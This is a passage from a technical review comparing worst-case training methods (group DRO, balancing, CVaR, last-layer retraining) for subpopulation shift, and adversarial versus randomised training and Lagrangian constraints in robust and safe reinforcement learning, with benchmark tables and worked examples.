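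Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 1.0 and 0.2, and $\eta$ is 0.1. If every round updates both groups, the harder group's weight is 0.52 after one round and 0.98 after fifty. In real training, the model would normally improve on the harder group well before round fifty, and some of the weight would move back. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss each round, but Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings. Their gradual version adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

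Balancing also gives rare groups more weight, but it fixes the weights in advance from group sizes, regardless of the model's loss on each group. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed set of weights leads to the group DRO solution, although finding those weights requires solving the worst-case problem first. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, group DRO can in principle find models that balancing cannot. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting ends up at 1.0. Fixed penalties can miss solutions in the same way when the trade-off curve is non-convex.

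### Group DRO needs strong regularisation

A network that fits every training image perfectly has almost no loss left in any group, so group DRO has almost nothing to reduce in the worst one. That is why it tied with ERM on the celebrity photographs under standard settings. Sagawa and colleagues got much better results when they kept the network from fitting perfectly, either by stopping training early or by raising the usual penalty on large weights (10,000-fold for Waterbirds). The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

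| Dataset and training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the network can't fit every training image, and ERM reached only 35.7% on the worst group even in training, while group DRO reached 97.5%. But strong regularisation makes ERM far worse than it needs to be, and nobody who cared about the rare group would choose those settings for it. The 63-point gap in the second row is therefore a poor measure of the value of the worst-case objective.

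For a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues searched over several settings for each method and added a balanced baseline, which draws from every group with equal probability. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 63.7%, balancing 88.0% and group DRO 91.4%. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Balancing achieved close to nine-tenths of group DRO's gain over ERM on both image datasets. On MultiNLI, however, balancing scored 64.8%, below both ERM at 66.4% and group DRO at 77.7%.

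An adjustment for group size helped group DRO here. Small groups generalise worse, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is adjustable. In the experiments with a strong penalty, this term alone raised the Waterbirds result from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### Equal tuning for every method

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested every method with 50 random combinations of settings per dataset and ran each combination five times. They balanced groups by subsampling, which discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest, and by reweighting, which keeps all the data but draws from each group equally often. They also tried reweighting by class alone, for example blond against not blond, which needs no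 group labels in training. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting classes | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

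Group DRO has the best mean, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and the differences among the methods that use group labels are within the noise. On Waterbirds, subsampling used only 224 of the 4,795 training images. A pass through the data took about 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 with group DRO, so the simpler method wins on training time.

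Subsampling was also less fussy. Without early stopping or a strong weight penalty it lost 1.5 points on average, while group DRO lost 10.3 and reweighting 12.0. (There are proofs, for simple models, that reweighting can leave the learned classifier unchanged unless something limits training.)

In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with the 63.7% and 47.8% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported for the same type of network. The wider search probably explains most of the increase, since it also varied the learning rate and batch size. On CelebA, group DRO's lead over ERM shrank from 41 points to 7. The search may have been slightly unfair to group DRO, though. The listed settings don't include the group-size term, and group DRO scored four points lower on Waterbirds than it had for Sagawa and colleagues.

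Later papers have kept using the weak baseline. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gives 46.9% for ERM on CelebA and 84.3% for reweighting groups. Idrissi and colleagues also got 84.3% for reweighting, but their ERM reached 79.7%. The 2025 figures imply a gain of 37 points from reweighting, but the controlled comparison found less than 5. The starting network also matters a great deal. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), a stronger ERM backbone raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.6% on one of nine datasets, though worst-group accuracy fell slightly on two others.

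### Group labels matter most for choosing the model

The researchers in these comparisons all chose settings and stopping points by worst-group accuracy on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training). Even methods that train without group labels therefore need them for validation. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average validation accuracy instead, every method's worst-group accuracy fell by at least ten points. Subsampling fell to 68.4%, group DRO to 65.6% and ERM to 57.9%, so subsampling overtook group DRO.

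Plain ERM with group labels only for the validation data gives 73.5% on average, while group DRO with group labels only for the training data gives 65.6%. The labels were more useful for picking a model than for training one. This is awkward for the worst-case objective, because picking a model by its worst group also optimises for the worst case, but much more crudely.

Designers without any group labels may still be able to choose a good model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They found that choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class was surprisingly effective. They also found that existing algorithms improve accuracy on small groups only under certain types of shift, and that improving worst-group accuracy can lower other measures, such as worst-case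 precision (the share of predictions of a class that are correct, for the class where that share is lowest).

### Retraining one layer

A network that relies on backgrounds may still have learned what the birds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by putting the test birds on plain grey backgrounds. An ERM network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the normal images scored 93.7% on the grey ones. Another, trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds, scored 38.4% on the normal images and 94% on the grey ones. Both networks had learned useful features of the birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

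Their remedy is to train a network with ERM, discard the last layer and fit a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. Fitting a single layer is just logistic regression, and takes minutes even on a collection of 1.2 million images. The results are very close to group DRO's, except on MultiNLI:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
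| ERM with a retrained last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 69.9% | 77.7% |

This method again needs less labelling than group DRO, since it uses no group labels for the training data. But the result is a little less impressive for two reasons. The group DRO figures match those in earlier papers, so the methods weren't compared under one tuning budget. Kirichenko and colleagues also took their balanced data from the validation set, which the other methods used only for choosing settings. On Waterbirds, that set is much less skewed than the training set. If waterbirds are equally common in both sets, the validation set has about 140 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues reasonably answer that anyone who has labelled data should train on it.

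### Why MultiNLI is different

Group DRO clearly beat the best balancing method on MultiNLI, by 8.4 points for Idrissi and colleagues and by 12.9 for Sagawa and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the correlation in MultiNLI is too mild for a remedy as drastic as balancing. Only about 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so detecting negation doesn't help a network much and it has to learn other features anyway. Balancing removes the correlation completely, and subsampling does so by discarding all but 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Group DRO can use all the data and adjust the group weights only as much as the losses require.

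The lost data can't be the whole explanation, because subsampling discards an even larger share of CelebA, keeping 5,548 of 162,770 photographs, and still roughly ties with group DRO. Recognising blond hair presumably takes fewer examples than recognising a contradiction, especially for a network already trained on millions of pictures. If so, group DRO is the better choice when a task needs a lot of data and the groups are very unequal in size. Many real problems probably fit that description better than Waterbirds does.

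### When nobody has labelled the training groups

CVaR needs only the examples with the highest loss, not group labels, so it is the obvious worst-case objective here. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) compared it with a simpler procedure. They trained a model briefly with ERM, collected the training examples it got wrong, and then trained a second model with ERM on data that included several copies of each of those examples. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land are about 1% of the training set but 19% of the first model's mistakes.

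| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |

This worst-case result is the opposite of what was expected, since CVaR was meant to protect small groups. The main difference seems to be that CVaR chooses its examples again at every step. On Waterbirds, the rare group's share of the chosen examples varied between 1% and 10% during training. Liu and colleagues' own method reached 77.1% worst-group accuracy when it rebuilt its list of mistakes every 10 passes through the data, compared with 88.6% when it did so every 50 passes.

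Just Train Twice did less well against a stronger baseline. When Idrissi and colleagues gave each method the same tuning budget, it averaged 74.1% and ERM averaged 73.5%, and reweighting the classes beat both. They didn't test CVaR, which might also improve with more tuning. Both Just Train Twice and CVaR also depend on group labels for validation. When Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy instead, Just Train Twice fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, and CVaR fell to 62.0% and 36.1%.

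### Domains the model has never seen

So far the test groups have been the same as the training groups. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested models on groups not seen in training, which is harder. Their benchmark, DomainBed, trains a model on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tests it on another, such as sketches. Group DRO treats each training domain as a group. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, tried 20 random settings for each, repeated everything three times and trained 45,900 networks in all. The table gives mean accuracy on unseen domains under three rules for choosing the final model.

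| Basis for choosing the model | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new images from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy on a training domain left out for the purpose | 63.8% | 61.8% |
| Accuracy on the test domain itself | 68.9% | 68.4% |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than a point under any of the rules. The third rule isn't available in practice, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it to show how much improving model selection might help. Their ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, which they attribute to a larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning.

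Most of group DRO's deficit comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2% under the first rule. Without DomainNet, group DRO trails by 0.4 points under the first rule and leads by about half a point under the third. The choice of rule made a bigger difference on a dataset of coloured digits, where invariant risk minimisation was level with ERM at 51.8% under the first rule but beat it by 70.2% to 58.5% under the third.

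DomainBed is weaker evidence against worst-case training than it looks. Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training domains, so it doesn't apply when a model trained on photographs and cartoons is tested on sketches. DomainBed also scores methods by their average across test domains rather than their lowest result. But it does show that protecting the worst training domain doesn't reliably help a model handle new ones.

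ERM has remained hard to beat on this benchmark. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that averaging or combining many trained models beats it but takes much more compute to train. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a new method led ERM by 2 to 4 points on three datasets when most of the network stayed fixed. When the whole network could adapt, the lead disappeared in the one case tested, where the new method scored 95.0% and ERM scored 95.1%.

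*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is another widely used benchmark, covering both new domains and changes in the mix of groups. Its version of CivilComments scores a model on whichever of 16 overlapping groups it does worst on. Group DRO can't handle overlapping groups directly, so Liu and colleagues trained it on four coarser ones. It scored 69.9%, and they note that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well.

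### Tables of data, and groups that are wrong

Group DRO looks better in recent work on tabular data, but the comparisons either omit the strongest alternative or don't isolate the effect of the objective. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), worst-group accuracy on the Adult dataset was 8% for ERM, 56% for group DRO and 61% for a new variant that allows for errors in the group distributions. DRO over a general set of distributions did worse than ERM, at 3%. The paper didn't test a balanced baseline, the most important comparison here.

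*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) adapts TabPFN, a pretrained network that classifies a new row of a table by comparing it with labelled rows. In a simulation with two common groups and two rare ones, TabPFN's accuracy averaged 66% across the groups but was about 31% on the worst group. For a typical row from a rare group, 23% of the network's attention went to labelled rows from the same group. Kim and colleagues estimated the groups by clustering, then used group DRO to adjust 8,320 of the network's parameters, which raised that share to 56%. On five real datasets, the adapted model had higher average worst-group accuracy than the original model and other robust methods that lack true group labels. Some of that gain may come from estimating the groups rather than from optimising for the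 worst one.

Group DRO and balancing both depend on how the data is divided into groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that some divisions raise worst-group accuracy under either method, while others push it below the baseline. Group DRO can tolerate mild errors in the groups. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant traits, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested changes within a group instead. It altered the mix of species in the rare group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped noticeably.

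### Choosing what a language model reads

One of the best-known uses of group DRO combines it with average-case training. *DoReMi* (2023) chooses how much of a language model's training data should come from each source, such as web pages, books and computer code. It treats each source as a group and trains a small model with group DRO. The loss is how much worse the small model does than a reference model, because otherwise the weight would go to sources that are simply hard to predict. The group weights, averaged over the run, then become the sampling proportions for a much larger model, which trains on the ordinary average loss.

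On the Pile, a large public collection of text, this sped up training by a factor of 2.6, and the proportions also worked for models 30 times larger than the one used to find them. The worst-case objective is used here to find good weights for balancing the data, so the large model doesn't have to train on weights that keep changing. But the speedup is relative to the Pile's default proportions, so it doesn't show whether a simpler mixture, such as equal amounts from every source, would have done just as well.

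## In reinforcement learning, does an adversary beat random variation?

An adversary does not reliably beat random variation. In a benchmark of five simulated robots, the best-known adversarial method did worse than random variation even in the worst case, and worse than ordinary training on average. A more careful worst-case method beat random variation in the worst case, but its lead was clearly larger than the noise on only one of the five robots, and random variation did better on average. In smaller comparisons from 2026, adversaries with a limit on their incentive to do damage mostly beat random variation, while adversaries without one had mixed results.

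### Policies, returns and robust decision processes

Researchers usually model a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state $s$, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The learner takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and a transition rule $p(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that chooses the actions, normally a neural network. Its expected return is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less:

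$$J(\pi,p) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

With the common choice $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition rule with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible rules. In this notation, the worst-case objective (left) and domain randomisation (right) are

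$$\max_\pi \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi,p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}}\, J(\pi,p).$$

The worst-case objective also depends on when the adversary moves. It can fix the physics before an episode starts, or choose again at every step after seeing the robot's state and action. In theory, the two versions have the same solution if the adversary's choice in one state never restricts its choice in another. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues point out in *RRLS* (2024) that most real tasks don't meet that condition. A robot's torso, for example, has the same mass in every state. A policy trained against a step-by-step adversary may therefore prepare for physics that never occurs.

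### Three training loops

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, started from the idea that an error in a simulator's physics acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot experiences something like a push against its direction of motion. Their method, RARL, trains a second network to apply such pushes at chosen points, for example the foot of a hopping robot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Training alternates between the two:

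1. Hold the adversary fixed and run the robot with both networks acting.
2. Use these runs to improve the policy, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
3. Hold the policy fixed and improve the adversary in the same way.
4. Return to step 1.

The adversary keeps learning because a policy could overfit to a fixed adversary. Its maximum force acts roughly like $\alpha$ in CVaR, since a stronger adversary concentrates training on a smaller fraction of very bad outcomes. Too much force makes learning unstable, and an extreme adversary can make the task impossible. On four simulated robots, Pinto and colleagues got higher average rewards with RARL than with ordinary training, even when nothing disturbed the robot. That comparison doesn't show whether random pushes would have worked as well.

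M2TD3 searches the physical parameters directly. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, built it on TD3, a standard algorithm in which a second network, the critic, predicts the return that an action will lead to. Their critic also receives the physical parameters $\omega$ as an input. It can therefore estimate how the policy would do with a heavier torso without another run of the simulator. The loop is:

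1. Draw parameters $\omega$, run an episode with them and store every step.
2. Train the critic on a random sample of stored steps.
3. Keep several candidates for the worst parameters, and find the one with the lowest predicted return.
4. Adjust the policy to raise that predicted return, and adjust the candidate to lower it.
5. Redraw any candidate that is too close to another or is rarely the worst.

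With a single candidate, the search could get stuck at a local minimum. The policy would then become robust to parameters near that point and stay weak elsewhere. (Other researchers train against a population of adversaries for a similar reason.)

Domain randomisation means drawing new physical parameters at the start of each episode and then training as usual, without an adversary or additional network. OpenAI used randomisation to train a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube.

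### Five robots with uncertain physics

The best direct comparison of these methods comes from Zouitine and colleagues' benchmark, RRLS. It uses a four-legged robot (Ant), a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, and a humanoid that has to stand up from the floor. Three physical parameters vary for each robot, often over a very wide range. For example, the walker's torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 5.0 (normally 3.53), and friction ranges from 0.1 to 4.0 (normally 0.7).

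Every method used TD3 as its base algorithm and trained for 5 million steps, with ten independent runs per robot, each using a different random seed. Zouitine and colleagues tested each policy on an evenly spaced grid of parameter values. The worst case is the lowest score on the grid, and the average case is the mean score.

Raw returns are hard to compare across robots. M2TD3's worst-case return is 274 on the hopper and 71,901 on the humanoid. The benchmark therefore rescales each score $v$:

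$$\text{scaled score} = \frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}|}.$$

Here $v_{\text{TD3}}$ is the raw score of plain TD3, which trained only on the normal physics. After normalisation, plain TD3 always scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, though other methods can score above 1 or below 0. On the walker, for example, the worst-case return is 114 for TD3, 2,214 for M2TD3 and 1,318 for randomisation, so randomisation's normalised score is (1,318 − 114)/(2,214 − 114), or 0.57.

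| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case: randomisation | 0.06 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Worst case: RARL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Worst case: M2TD3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average case: randomisation | 1.65 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.68 |
| Average case: RARL | 0.69 | −1.30 | −0.99 | 0.47 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
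| Average case: M2TD3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The order was reversed on the worst case, where randomisation averaged 0.52 and RARL 0.33. Randomisation did better on HalfCheetah, the hopper and the walker, and RARL on Ant and the humanoid. (The paper's text has these the wrong way round, but its scaled and raw results both agree with the table.) A fifth method, whose adversary interferes with the robot's actions, scored −0.58 on both measures and did worse than plain TD3 on the worst case for every robot.

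The results for M2TD3 are much more favourable to worst-case training. Overall, it had better worst-case performance than randomisation, and its average performance was better than plain TD3's. Its average was lower than randomisation's, which is expected because M2TD3 is designed to optimise the worst case.

M2TD3 probably did so much better than RARL partly because its assumptions match the test. It assumes that the parameters stay fixed during an episode, as they do in the benchmark, whereas RARL's adversary acts at every step. Randomisation may have done as well as M2TD3 on HalfCheetah because HalfCheetah needs less protection. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that it is so well balanced, even with altered mass or friction, that a cautious policy adds little benefit.

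### How much of the difference is noise

Results often varied widely across the ten seeds. On the humanoid, M2TD3's worst-case return is 7,324 points above plain TD3's, but its standard deviation across seeds is 24,317, or 3.3 on the scaled measure. The scaled humanoid scores of 0.04, 0.44 and 1.0 are therefore practically indistinguishable.

The scaling makes this worse by giving every robot the same weight. M2TD3's worst-case return is 11% higher than TD3's on the humanoid and 19 times as high on the walker, but the scaling counts both gains as 1. Without the humanoid, randomisation's mean rises to 0.64 and RARL's falls to 0.30.

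As a rough test, a difference between two methods is unlikely to be chance if it is more than twice its standard error. M2TD3's worst-case lead over randomisation is 9.6 standard errors on Ant and 1.8 on the walker. On the other three robots, the two methods are less than one standard error apart, so most of the evidence that M2TD3 beats randomisation comes from Ant. Randomisation beats RARL by 8.1 standard errors on HalfCheetah and 3.8 on the walker, but RARL beats randomisation by 3.5 on Ant. The choice of robot matters at least as much as the choice between an adversary and random draws.

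### Why random draws work better here than on images

Training on random noise gave image classifiers almost no protection, but random sampling covers three physical parameters much more easily than 3,072 colour values. Suppose a policy fails only when each of the three parameters is in the fifth of its range nearest one particular end. If each episode draws the parameters uniformly, this happens with probability $0.2^3$, or once in 125 episodes. With episodes of at most 1,000 steps, 5 million training steps include at least 5,000 episodes, so the policy meets these conditions at least 40 times on average. The same calculation for an image gives a probability of $0.2^{3072}$, which is effectively zero.

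This probably explains much of randomisation's success. But the policy may not learn enough from 40 bad episodes in 5,000, because they contribute less than 1% of its average return. An adversary should also become more useful as the number of uncertain parameters grows.

In this benchmark, randomisation also had the advantage of training on exactly the range that the test covered. A designer who doesn't know the right range can easily choose one that is too wide. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained on very different physics may become cautious even on the normal robot, and recommends measuring the robot as accurately as practical before randomising what remains uncertain. Experiments in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) support this advice. Narrow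 randomisation often did better than no randomisation, but widening the range further could undo the gain. Randomising too widely may therefore make a policy too cautious, as a worst-case objective can.

### Random and learned pushes on the same body

RRLS compares RARL and randomisation as complete methods. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also separates the effect of a learned adversary from the effect of pushing the robot at all. Lee and Lee trained policies to balance a pole on a cart, with 20 seeds per method. One baseline used random masses, another used random sideways forces, and RARL learned its forces. Their own method, CoDRA, trains an adversary to maximise the total cost divided by the total squared force, so pushing harder improves the adversary's objective only if the cost rises proportionally faster than the squared force. The table gives mean costs, so lower is better.

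| Training method | Normal conditions | Strong constant force | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Randomising the masses worked best when the masses changed, and RARL did best under a strong force, though it hardly improved on ordinary training in that test. RARL beat mass randomisation by a wide margin there mainly because randomising the masses made the policy much worse at resisting forces. Training with random forces did badly in the same test, perhaps partly because the forces were too strong. About 40% of the draws exceeded the limit that Lee and Lee set for the learned adversaries.

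The results changed with a second pole on top of the first, which makes a fall much more likely. Training with random forces beat RARL in tests with no force or weak forces, and in eight of nine combinations of masses, but RARL did better under strong forces. CoDRA beat both at every force level. At a force of 2, its cost was 0.62, compared with 2.54 for random forces, and at a force of 4 it was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL. With altered masses, CoDRA's average lead over random forces was within the noise.

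A learned adversary can thus provide a benefit that random pushes don't, but RARL's did so only under strong forces. The test forces were constant, not chosen to do the most damage, so these figures measure performance under an unfamiliar push rather than the worst possible one.

### Beyond the training range

Real robots may well meet conditions outside their training range. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) trained a simulated drone to carry loads of up to 0.25 kg on cables of up to half a metre, then tested it with a 0.5 kg load on a one-metre cable and with stronger disturbances. After ordinary training, the drone had an average tracking error of 18.2 cm and crashed in 40% of flights. Randomisation reduced these figures to 14.6 cm and 12%, and RARL reduced them to 15.2 cm and 25%.

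The errors leave out flights that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed most look better than they were. The crash rates are also imprecise. Kim and Sreenath say the rates come from 20 flights, so the gap between 12% and 25% would be only two or three crashes, although 12% of 20 isn't a whole number.

Kim and Sreenath's own method, RAPO, had an error of 9.4 cm and no crashes. It trains on a collection of simulators with different physics and uses two adversaries. One gives more weight to the simulators where the policy does badly, within a limit on how far the weights may move from the starting mix. The other makes the predicted outcome of each step more pessimistic, also within a limit. On a walking robot, Kim and Sreenath switched both adversaries off and kept the training budget the same, which reduced the method to ordinary training on a random mix of simulators. The returns of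 this version fell most steeply outside the training range. This is good evidence for an adversary with limits, since little else differed between the two versions, though RAPO needs more computation per step.

Random variation can also help with problems that were absent from training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applied it to a language model that uses software tools. The training included no runtime errors, but it reduced the accuracy lost to them by 8.4 points, or about 27%. This was probably because the model had learned to keep retrying.

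### A larger benchmark that doesn't settle the question

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is a much broader benchmark. Its main experiment compares 14 robust algorithms with six standard ones under 220 altered conditions, in walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Some of the algorithms learn by acting in a simulator and others only from fixed datasets. A score of 0 is usually the level of a random policy, and 100 that of an expert or another strong reference.

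The conditions fall into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level multiplies gravity by 0.9 or 1.1 and the most severe by 0.6 or 1.4. Both the robust and the standard algorithms got worse as the conditions became harder. The robust ones led by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1, their smallest lead, at the most severe.

This lead does not measure worst-case training, because Chen and colleagues' group of robust methods includes domain randomisation and methods that add simulated data or smooth a policy's responses. The scores are also averages over the altered conditions, not results for the worst one. Part of the lead comes from stronger base algorithms. One family of methods scored 9.8 points above the average standard algorithm but only 2.5 points above the algorithm it was built on.

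A second experiment tested different kinds of change separately on the hopping robot. Randomisation combined with SAC, a standard learning algorithm, did best when the physics changed or signals arrived late. ATLA-SA did best when the changes affected the robot's observations or actions. ATLA-SA trains a second network to alter what the policy observes, and adds a penalty when a small change in the observation changes the policy's output.

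Each winning method had an advantage. Three of the five altered-physics tests changed the strength of the robot's motors, one of the three quantities randomisation had varied in training. ATLA-SA had a memory of the last 100 steps and trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 1 million for randomisation. None of the methods it was compared with in this experiment trained on randomly noisy observations, so its success doesn't show that an adversary was necessary.

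The appendix to *RobustRLlib* comes closest to comparing RARL with randomisation, but it groups the two in one family and reports only the family's average gain of 6.6 points over the base algorithms. Separate scores would still be hard to interpret, because in the main experiment randomisation used SAC, while RARL used two algorithms of a different type that generally do worse than SAC on the walking robots. RRLS is smaller but gives a fairer comparison, because all its methods use TD3.

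Chen and colleagues also combined several changes, such as altered friction, motor noise and delayed actions. Under the combined changes, ATLA-SA and the strongest method that learns from fixed data both fell below half of their normal scores. High task performance didn't guarantee safety. In a drawer-opening task, randomisation matched the best method's success rate but exceeded the safety limit in every episode.

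## In safe reinforcement learning, are penalties and multipliers enough?

In a fixed environment, a simple multiplier is competitive with more complex ways of enforcing a safety limit, although the policy often breaks the limit during training. A multiplier alone is not enough when the physics changes. In the most direct comparison, policies trained under random physics stayed within their limit in 76% of tests, while policies trained against damaging changes did so in up to 88%. Penalising actions with unpredictable results has worked better than plain randomisation on both simulated and real robots, but none of the studies below compares that penalty with an adversary that tries to make the policy less safe.

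### A price for unsafe steps

Researchers usually describe safety with a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost $c(s,a)$ to the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary decision process, and sets a limit $d$ on a policy's expected total cost:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi,p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi,p) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses episodes of 1,000 steps and limits the average number of unsafe steps per episode to 100. A policy with no unsafe steps in nine episodes out of ten and 900 in the tenth averages 90, so it meets the limit.

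As in other constrained problems, a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ can set the penalty for each unit of cost. Each round of training measures the policy's average cost per episode, $C$, updates the policy to increase its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, and then replaces $\lambda$ with $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C-d))$, where $d$ is the limit on average cost and $\eta$ is a small step size.

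Suppose the limit is 20, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.01. If the policy's average cost is 50, the new multiplier is $0.5 + 0.01 \times (50-20) = 0.8$. An action that brings 0.6 more reward for one more unit of cost was worth taking before the update but not after it. If the average cost then falls to 30, $\lambda$ rises to 0.9. If the average cost falls to 10 after that, $\lambda$ drops back to 0.8.

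The policy in this example exceeded the limit for two rounds before the multiplier had risen enough to correct it. A larger $\eta$ makes the multiplier react sooner but also more likely to overshoot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that Lagrangian methods don't guarantee zero violations during learning, and that physical systems often need separate safeguards in training and in use.

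### Multipliers against a more elaborate constraint method

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) ran the best-known test of the Lagrangian method in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added multipliers to PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that limit how far a policy can move in one update. They compared both with Constrained Policy Optimisation (CPO), a method designed for constrained problems, on a new set of simulated tasks called Safety Gym. In one task, which As, Qu and colleagues (2025) also use in *SPiDR*, a robot earns reward by moving towards a target and incurs a cost when it hits a vase, knocks one into motion or enters a hazard zone.

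CPO has no price that builds up over training. At every update it solves a small optimisation problem for the change $\Delta$ in the policy's parameters:

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_{\text{old}} + b^\top \Delta \le d \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta.$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are estimates of how reward and cost change with the parameters, $C_{\text{old}}$ is the current policy's cost, and the last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one. CPO looks for the small step with the highest estimated reward that should keep the cost within the limit. It then checks the step and shortens it if necessary.

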